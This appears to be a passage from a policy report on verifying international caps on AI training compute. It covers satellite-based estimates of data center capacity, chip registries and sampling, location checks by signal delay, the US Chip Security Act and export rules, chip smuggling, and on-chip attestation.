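None of this takes advanced technology, but it intrudes deeply on a state's control of its citizens. The government would have to order people who work on a strategic technology to meet a rival's officials in private, and promise not to punish them for what they say. It might also have to let them accept foreign rewards. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The score of 4 reflects little of this because a private meeting with an employee rates about the same on the scale as a visit to a server room. A government that tightly restricts its citizens' contact with foreigners might prefer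 to admit inspectors to a data center.

### Staff interviews

Interviews can catch people who do not intend to report anything, because members of a group that has agreed on a false story may contradict each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would make interviews easier for a government to accept, but employees are less likely to admit a violation while an official from their own country is listening.

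The studies disagree about lie detection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes sponsoring research on it and using the results as an extra layer of screening, though it concedes that scientists have not established the polygraph as a reliable screening tool. Baker and colleagues agree that better lie detection could make interviews more reliable, but they decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

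Automation threatens interviews and whistleblower programs because fewer people will know about a violation if AI systems do most of the research. Managers and data center staff would still know something, and Baker and colleagues suggest that AI engineers could be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than close monitoring of people. Automation could therefore also reduce the need for checks on researchers, but only if the verifier can find the computers running the AI systems.

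### Intelligence gathering

Spying needs no consent, so the prover has no say in how intrusive it is. The table gives it a range of scores because it could mean reading public papers, intercepting messages, recruiting an employee or breaking into a company's network.

Rivals already spy on each other and photograph each other from space without an agreement. Baker and colleagues prefer to leave spying to national agencies, because authorizing an international body to spy would expose states to a new risk. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. Countries with weaker intelligence services could rely on countries with stronger ones. If an agreement included the United States and China, for example, a third country might trust each to watch the other.

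A treaty can make some of this observation legitimate without permitting every kind of espionage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that American and Russian arms treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly authorized national technical means and prohibited interference with them. States could similarly agree not to hide data centers from satellites and still prosecute anyone who spies inside a laboratory.

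Wasil and colleagues observe that evidence from spying often comes from classified sources, so a government may be unable to show other countries why it believes a violation has occurred. It could still use the evidence to decide where to request an inspection.

Intelligence gathering matters most when the forbidden activity is small in scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end Nvidia chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The paper identifies no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A ban on such research would have to rely heavily on spies and whistleblowers, however intrusive states found them.

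### Attestation by a rival's hardware

On-chip attestation brings no visitors, but if one of two rivals designed the chips, the other has to trust them.

Baker and colleagues suggest that states could disclose chip designs, take apart random samples and oversee manufacturing. These steps would raise attestation's score for physical entry from 0 to 1. They would also raise its score for information from 1 to 2, because they expose chipmakers' secrets. Its total would then be 6, the same as for off-chip devices.

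A separate worry is control, since some proposals would have chips slow down or stop unless the verifier regularly confirms that they are complying. A rival could then shut down a country's data centers during a dispute. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a small set of the prover's own chips issues the permissions, while the verifier monitors everything those chips send and receive. The verifier would know about every permission but could not refuse one. This version would reduce the equipment score in the table from 2 to 1.

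### Whether a single ranking survives

One check is clearly less intrusive than another if it scores no higher on any component and lower on at least one. By this test, satellite images come below a chip registry, and a registry comes below everything that involves visitors or special hardware. Above the registry the order splits in two:

- **People:** data center inspections, then inspections of AI developers, then resident auditors.
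- **Machines:** location checks, then on-chip attestation, then attestation with a remote lock, then off-chip devices.

Each list runs from less to more intrusive, but comparisons between the lists depend on what a government minds most. With equal weights, data center inspections score 3 and on-chip attestation scores 4. If physical entry counts *w* times as much as each of the other components, inspections score *w* + 2 and attestation stays at 4, so inspections are more intrusive when *w* is greater than 2. A government that fears foreign visitors and one that fears foreign hardware could reasonably rank the two in opposite orders.

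Intelligence gathering belongs on neither list, and the stronger whistleblower program would rank much higher on the first if the scale included a state's control over its citizens. A single spectrum from satellites to embedded evaluators therefore summarizes the less intrusive mechanisms reasonably well, but it is misleading for checks that involve people or hardware inside the prover's territory.

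### Expert opinion on acceptability

There is no well-known survey of which checks officials or experts would accept. The 18 interviews by Baker and colleagues come closest in form, but they were meant to find errors and omissions and to answer technical questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for developing verification hardware that rival states could use. At one extreme, the hardware could be ready for production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and at the other, it is impossible. These estimates concern feasibility, and a government could still refuse hardware that worked.

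The UN board expects resistance from states that see verification as a threat to their systems' security or as interference in their domestic affairs. Wasil and colleagues think a state's willingness to accept verification will depend on how much it distrusts the other side, how worried it is about advanced AI, and which risks worry it most. If so, a survey taken today might not predict what the same officials would accept after a serious accident.

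States may also change what an agreement bans to avoid intrusive verification. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which were the category that required such verification, according to War on the Rocks.

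## What satellites, energy data and trade records can show

An AI agreement designed like the 1963 test ban would depend on satellite images, energy data, and records of trade and payments, which B can collect without A's consent. B can use this evidence to estimate fairly well how much computing a large site could do, but can learn very little about what the site has done.

### What images show

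From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse or factory. To tell them apart, Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on the cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, the backup generators along its sides, and the nearby substation that connects it to the grid. The details vary by country. In China, for example, the substation is often inside its own building.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests ordinary optical satellite images on two sites and concludes that they are good for following construction but poor for finding data centers from scratch. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of a 100-megawatt data center were complete. An image taken eighteen days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing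 completion in August.

The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although the permits allowed 15, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. Outside observers had caught a violation and helped to end it, but they had public permits to compare with the photographs, and nobody stopped them from flying over the site. A rival state could close its airspace to aircraft, but it could not close the orbits above it to satellites.

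Some images also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, where colored smears on the cooling fans indicate that the blades are turning. Other signs of activity are water vapor above the towers and cars parked outside. One of the campus's three zones has too little cooling for AI work, which suggests it does ordinary computing.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because the heat from chips is difficult to mask. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details as small as 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to be enough to show heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but it lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

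### From cooling equipment to chips

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much computing equipment a building can support. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures their fans. It then estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

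IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, gives the number of chips. Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model uses these details to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which agrees almost exactly with the water flow stated in a permit. In the two cases where Epoch AI had the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference, such as a chip count, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor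 of 1.4 of the truth.

These checks probably make the model look somewhat better than it is, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data. Estimates based on product specifications alone could be off by up to a factor of two. Misidentifying the type of cooling can also cause large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

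Documents help correct such errors. American data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often include blueprints and the owner's name. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. But many governments do not publish such permits, and the plans described in them may change. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also depends on plentiful public data. It covers 403 large American sites and uses machine learning to estimate missing power capacities from building area and other features.

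On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage of a particular rival could be much lower. Globaia's *The Build-out* describes a version of the database in which only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, and attributes the gap to the limits of open sources. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, so these figures are a minimum for what a major power could find.

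### What a 100-megawatt site could do

Suppose B's analysts conclude that one of A's sites draws 100 megawatts. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, needs about 1.4 kilowatts including supporting equipment, so the site could hold roughly 70,000 of them. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40 percent utilization, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, below the cap of 10²⁶.

That figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI, and the H100 handles these about twice as fast. Newer chips also do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that power at the record-holding sites has doubled every ten months, which is slower than the growth in computing capacity.

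The table updates the example with two real sites, Horinger and the one in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, each scaled to 100 megawatts. The calculation uses a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.3, which is typical according to Epoch AI, and keeps utilization at 40 percent. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Operations in 30 days | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
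|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70,000 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 41 |
| H100, 8-bit | 70,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 21 |
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger in 2026 | 37,000 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 40 |
| Google chips, as at Omaha in 2026 | 65,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 23 |
| Google chips, as projected for Omaha in 2028 | 176,000 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 8 |

The same electricity could therefore support almost five times as much computing in one case as in another, and B cannot see which chips A has inside the building. Even if B knew that the chips matched Omaha's current mix, an error of a factor of 1.4 would put the monthly total anywhere from 0.9 to 1.9 × 10²⁶, a range that includes the cap.

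Greater precision would not help B much. Every site in the table could pass 10²⁶ within six weeks, so B learns only that A could have broken the cap, as any large data center could if it ran for long enough.

### What the chips were doing

A month's work at the Omaha rate could be one forbidden training run, chatbot answers or small experiments, and the chips might have been idle part of the time. Epoch AI often cannot determine which company uses a site, let alone for what. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the project, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference. A satellite could confirm that the building exists, but not that DeepSeek has kept to its plan.

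Electricity use might eventually provide better evidence. During training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange data in step, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for this rhythm on a single Nvidia A100, where it changes a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. The signal should be clearer in a cluster, because the rhythm of *N* chips training in step grows in proportion to *N*, while unrelated fluctuations from their power controllers grow only with √*N*. With 10,000 chips, the rhythm would be 100 times larger relative to these fluctuations than it is on one chip.

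The prediction still needs testing on a whole facility, where power measurements are proprietary. Some operators may also smooth their power use to protect the grid, so a steady load would not prove that a site was hiding anything. B could not detect the rhythm from a satellite image or a monthly electricity total. It would need A's consent to take frequent measurements close to the chips, such as with a power meter inside the data center.

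Remote observation gives moderate assurance about the size of a declared computing site and very little about its use. If A declared 50 megawatts at a site with enough cooling for 150, B would probably notice. But B could not tell from outside if A reported a forbidden training run as inference.

### Energy, customs and financial records

Unlike most commercial buildings, a large data center draws a lot of power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could obtain grid data through espionage. They note that economists have tested China's reported growth against its electricity use. B could similarly check whether A's declared data centers account for the power that A's grid delivers, though a 10-megawatt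 site would be too small to notice in the national total.

Energy evidence also weakens over time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, which would cut the power needed for a given amount of computing by more than a third annually.

Customs records could show a surge in chip imports that known data centers do not account for. Wasil and colleagues suggest building on Blue Lantern, an American program that checks the buyers of exported weapons before and after delivery. Import records show less when a country makes its own chips, as China does with the Huawei chips at Horinger.

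Financial records may be harder to avoid, because a 100-megawatt facility costs about $3 billion at Epoch AI's typical rate. In one case Wasil and colleagues describe, a bank's report of suspicious activity led American investigators to an international bribery scheme, and more than $100 million was seized. But banks report to their own governments, so B would mostly see payments that passed through its own or its allies' banks. It might learn little about money that A's government paid to a domestic chipmaker.

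Sales data put a rough limit on how many AI chips could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote. They think further research could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which is still far too many to rule out a secret project.

### Finding an undeclared site

Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to estimating how likely an undeclared site is to be noticed, though they describe the chances in words rather than as probabilities. The next table combines their findings with the time each site would need to reach 10²⁶ operations, again assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization.

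| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Detection from outside | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Likely; hard to conceal, but not impossible | 15 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Likely if nobody is hiding it; uncertain otherwise | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Difficult; resembles many commercial buildings | 4 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Infeasible from images | 40 years |

The 10-megawatt boundary comes from one small test by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His image classifier recognized every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Nobody in the test was trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centers. They also cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for analysts to examine individually, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

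Whether remote observation is good enough depends heavily on the cap, which published proposals set anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need four years to exceed a cap of 10²⁷, giving B many chances to find it. Under a cap of 10²⁴, a site a tenth as large could exceed the limit in 15 days. Remote observation therefore gives fairly high assurance against large undeclared sites but little against small ones. It could provide much of the verification needed for a high cap but would be a weak basis for verifying a strict one.

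Distributed training could reduce this assurance further by letting developers combine many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have used chips spread across continents to train models of up to 10 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading models. It warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development, is less worried. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such an operation would need tens of thousands of installations, with technicians visiting each one, and that the organizers could never be sure nobody would report it. This is a good reason to doubt that a very large network could stay secret. But the argument depends on informants, intelligence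 agencies and inspections, so satellites would matter less even if MIRI is right.

### Why states already accept observation

Remote observation is the easiest kind of check to accept because states already do it to one another and cannot do much to prevent it. Epoch AI could publish its estimates without Huawei admitting anyone to Horinger. Remote observation already operates between rivals, which is the strongest grade of evidence in the terms used earlier, although A tolerates it more than consents to it. A's toleration does not extend to flights through its airspace or spies in its electricity company.

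American and Russian treaties banned interference with satellites, which turned tolerating them into a legal duty. The last of these treaties, New START, has expired, and for the first time since 1972 no treaty limits the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons. The satellites remain, but a new agreement on AI would have to restore their legal protection.

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images more cooperatively, to check what states have told it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Wasil and colleagues suggest an AI agreement could likewise combine a ban on interference with an exchange of data. The exchange might help B more than the ban, since images are much more useful for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one. A would then have to give B the locations of its data centers, including any its armed forces use.

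## Chip registries and location checks under export controls

Even if A gave B the locations of its data centers, B would still need to know which chips were in them. B could find this in a chip registry, and location checks could test whether each chip was roughly where the registry listed it. No two rival states run such a system for AI chips. The nearest equivalent is American export control, the licensing system the United States uses to decide who abroad may buy its advanced chips.

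### Following a chip from factory to disposal

A registry would begin at the factory, where each chip receives a serial number and, in newer models, a secret cryptographic key stored in the hardware. Later entries would record the server that holds the chip, every sale, its arrival at a data center, any return for repair, and its destruction. Sender and receiver would each report a transfer, so a mismatch between their entries would tell B where to look. For each owner, the totals have to balance:

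chips held now = chips at the last count + chips received − chips passed on − chips destroyed

A registry needs the most care when chips are first registered and when they are reported destroyed. B could compare the number of newly registered chips with the number of silicon wafers the factory processed, allowing for chips that failed testing. When an owner reports a chip destroyed, someone would have to witness the destruction or examine the remains, because the owner could otherwise write off a working chip as scrap.

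The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies in the chip trade to give the Commerce Department information on request. The Congressional Budget Office expects companies to have this information readily available (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). It estimates that the department would need ten more employees to write rules, process licenses and prepare reports, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The estimate therefore does not include a large staff of inspectors.

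Inspectors would not have to count every chip to test a registry. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors choose *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose A registers 70,000 chips at one site, as many H100s as 100 megawatts can support.

| Chips missing | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance of detection |
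|---|---|
| 7,000 | 29 |
| 700 | about 300 |
| 70 | about 3,000 |

The sample size inspectors need depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the registry. A sample of 300 would be about as likely to reveal a 1 percent loss from a national registry of a million chips as from a smaller one. But 1 percent of a million is 10,000 chips, enough to reach the 10²⁶ cap in about five months. To detect 700 missing chips among a million, inspectors would need to sample about 4,300.

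These figures assume that the owner cannot prepare for the visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits and argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but this is a standard point in nuclear inspection. Sampling also misses any chip that was never entered in the registry.

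### Measuring distance by signal delay

A location check can test the registry between inspections. It has four steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

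Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and they have to cover the distance twice:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that its owner has registered in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away. If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometers of the server. That rules out China, because the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fiber, and more than 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

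A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less than a fast one. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers away, but it could also be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Routers, indirect cables and the chip's own calculations all add time. Using more servers helps because each reply limits the chip to a circle around that server, but near a border the area where the circles overlap may still include both countries. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* reports that the former engineer Tim Fist expects such checks to identify the country a chip is in.

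The basic method already works on existing hardware. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites demonstrations on Nvidia's H100. Alphabet reportedly uses a similar method to protect its own AI chips from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). But Alphabet owns both the chips and the network, and has no reason to deceive itself. Between rivals, the result is reliable only to the extent that the secret key is secure and both sides trust the server.

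### Limits of a location check

Export controls and an AI agreement require different information about location. An export official wants to know whether a chip has left Malaysia for China. B wants to know whether a chip in A's territory is in the data center where A declared it, rather than in a secret one elsewhere in A. To distinguish two buildings 10 kilometers apart, the server would have to measure the delay to within about a tenth of a millisecond. B would probably need servers at or beside A's data centers, which would make the check much more intrusive than the version in American proposals.

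A chip that does not respond to a location check may be missing, broken, switched off or on a network with no outside connection. If 1 percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips failed to respond, someone would have to explain about 200,000 cases. The check is therefore most useful for choosing which sites to inspect.

A location check does not show who is using a chip or what it computes, which are questions for attestation. For example, a Chinese company can rent computing in Malaysia without moving any hardware. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted this practice through a new rule, which it presents as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around export limits (BIS, 2026).

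The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains, an exporter now needs a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center that already serves such companies has 90 days to obtain a license. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. About 750 H100s reach this threshold, and they would need more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers much smaller users than a treaty with that cap would.

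### The Chip Security Act

Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by December 5, 2026. Lawmakers introduced the House bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, the Senate's version of the defense bill was due to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

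The requirements became looser as the bill advanced. Rehman compares the original with the committee's version. The House Rules Committee (2025) published a draft between the two. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a later version as an amendment to the House defense bill in June 2026 (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| Text | What an exported AI chip would need | Deadline after enactment | Reports of possible diversion |
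|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Location verification | 180 days | Required |
| August 2025 | A mechanism that permits location verification | One year | Required |
| March 2026 | A mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted the chip, as far as practicable | One year | Required |
| June 2026 | The same, but only as far as it fits the Commerce Department's own recommendations | One year | Optional |

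Under the June text, the department could require periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic statements from a trusted company that controls the chips, location checks by signal delay, or another method that gives significant confidence. A chip might therefore comply without ever connecting to a location server. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and buyers.

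The department would have the power to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chip. These records would amount to a registry, but the department would not have to keep them. Rehman wants Congress to make the registry compulsory, partly because the records could later help to verify a treaty.

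The June text also has large exemptions. It does not apply to chips inside the United States, and it would cover a chip already abroad only if its owner exported it again or transferred it within the foreign country. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, the department could also waive any requirement that put too great a burden on American competitiveness, if other conditions were met.

When Representative Bill Foster first described his plan in 2025, he wanted rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters. Lawmakers later gave up the second feature. The later texts do not direct the department to require a kill switch, which could disable a chip remotely, or a geofence, which would limit where it works. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* incorrectly says that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features. The June text provides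 only that nothing in it directs the department to require them, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. A Chinese official would notice that difference, though it may not worry an American buyer.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has questioned the need for tracking and warned of its risks. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* recounts that in May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of chip smuggling to China. That August the company published a statement under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company argued that a hidden means of control would eventually give hackers and hostile governments a way in.

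The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster, who sponsors the bill, recalls the reaction of Nvidia's own representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

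His account is believable because Nvidia has already built a location tool. In December 2025 the company announced optional software that data center operators can install to monitor their chips, including their location. It can estimate which country a chip is in from the delay in the chip's replies to Nvidia's servers, and it works first on the Blackwell generation. Nvidia says the software can't control a chip or shut it down.

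The company therefore seems to object less to measuring location than to being legally required to do so, and to anything that resembles remote control. Voluntary software helps an honest operator keep track of expensive equipment, but it gives little assurance about a smuggler, who can choose not to install it. An AI agreement would have to make the check compulsory for every registered chip, and the state that owns the chips would have to trust software from a company subject to a rival's laws.

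### Beijing and the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and provide supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator referred to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any.

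In the weeks that followed, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. After Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers with AI chips, the state news agency Xinhua accused Washington of turning the chip trade into surveillance.

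These reactions suggest that Beijing would resist location checks designed and run by Americans, but they are weaker evidence that it would reject any location check. The regulator grouped tracking with remote shutdown, although shutdown gives the verifier control and tracking provides only information. China also has a commercial reason to steer buyers toward Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, so security may not have been the only motive.

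Beijing later became more flexible. In January 2026 the United States changed its policy on H200-class chips, which are considerably more powerful than the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set terms for selling them to China. The Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States, and requires the final buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. Later that month China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy H200s, according to a Reuters report that the Washington Examiner cites.

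Six months after the H20 summons, the Chinese government allowed Chinese companies to buy American chips that came with American conditions. But those conditions rely on the buyer to police its own customers, which is much less intrusive than having a server outside China regularly check each chip's location.

### Smuggling and the missing entries

A registry that began now would be incomplete because it would miss chips that have already been smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody observes most of the trade. The estimate covers only one year, so the total is probably larger.

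If all 140,000 chips were H100s and worked together, they could reach 10²⁶ operations in about ten days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed. The chips are probably split among many buyers, and no single project could use them all. But even the low estimate exceeds the number of missing chips that careful sampling would detect at a single site.

Criminal cases show that large-scale smuggling is a real risk. A week before the House committee voted on the Chip Security Act, American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Prosecutions are a poor basis for estimating the total amount of smuggling because they reveal only the schemes that investigators found. To help uncover more schemes, the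 Senate passed a separate bill in May 2026 that would reward whistleblowers (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

An American registry would have a second gap, because it would not include chips that China makes for itself. Both gaps would be easier to close under a treaty than under export controls, which give a company holding smuggled chips good reason to hide them from American officials. If China joined an agreement, it could declare all its chips, including the smuggled and domestic ones, in exchange for a promise that nobody would be punished for how they obtained them. The United States would then worry only about chips that China still left out. Washington might find such an amnesty hard to accept because it would reward years of evasion, and American officials would still have no complete sales record to check the declaration against.

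### Buyers that accept close oversight

Some governments and companies have agreed to extensive monitoring when they could not get the chips otherwise. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. The American program for approved data centers, whose inventory logs were mentioned earlier, also requires applicants to agree to on-site reviews by American officials.

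Because these conditions are binding, they are stronger evidence of acceptance than anything in the Chip Security Act, which is still a bill. But the reward makes them easier to accept, since 35,000 GB300s are worth well over a billion dollars and neither Gulf state can make a substitute. The two governments are also American security partners, so they have less reason than China to fear that a list of their data centers would be used to plan attacks.

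Partners do not accept every condition, though. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into tiers for chip licenses. Industry and American partners and allies objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule instead adds license requirements for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the United States sees a risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the sale.

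### From supplier to rival

B does not have a supplier's leverage over A if A already owns enough chips or can make its own. China's growing supply of Huawei chips therefore weakens the comparison each year. American pressure could also encourage China to move to hardware that no American registry will cover. The waiver in the June text partly addresses this concern.

The checks are also one-sided. An agreement between rivals would probably require American data centers to answer location requests from servers that China trusts, and American companies to list their chips for Chinese officials. The American measures don't show whether Washington would allow this. The exemption for chips inside the United States suggests that Congress has not been willing to impose even an American-run check at home, though such a check would do little to stop smuggling abroad, which is the bill's purpose.

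Export controls offer better evidence about how to design a check than about whether rivals would accept it. Foster's original plan for a startup lock is no longer in the bill, Nvidia rejects kill switches, and China's regulator treated remote shutdown as a threat. A treaty that included remote control of chips would therefore start with opposition in both the United States and China. A registry has met less resistance, perhaps because it can work without any foreign access to the chips.

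Rivals have also accepted something close to a registry for weapons. Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each missile a unique identifier, exchanged updated lists twice a year and let inspectors check samples. Each government kept its own records, and neither had to install the other's tracking equipment in its missiles. An AI registry could work the same way, with A and B each collecting data from their own companies and exchanging it. There would be far more chips than missiles, and many would be privately owned, but neither state would have to depend on the other as a supplier.

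## Tests of attestation on chips and monitoring devices beside them

Even with a complete registry and working location checks, B would not know whether A's chips had trained a forbidden model. Attestation inside the chips could help B find out, and so could monitoring devices beside them. Researchers tested parts of both approaches in 2025 and 2026, mostly on a few chips at a time.

### How a chip attests to its software

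Attestation has four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, where software cannot read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the original. Engineers call this step measurement.
3. As in a location check, B sends the chip a random number to sign. The signed report also contains the measurement, and the number stops A from passing off an old report as a new one.
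4. B checks the signature against the certificate and compares the measurement with a list of software that both states have approved.

B can do all this without knowing where the chip is. Harack and colleagues suggest repeating such checks every few seconds, so A would have little time to modify the hardware unnoticed.

The signed report identifies the software but does not show how A uses it. An approved training program could carry out a permitted run or one ten times too large, so the approved software would also have to keep a signed log of the chip's work. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other method they examine.

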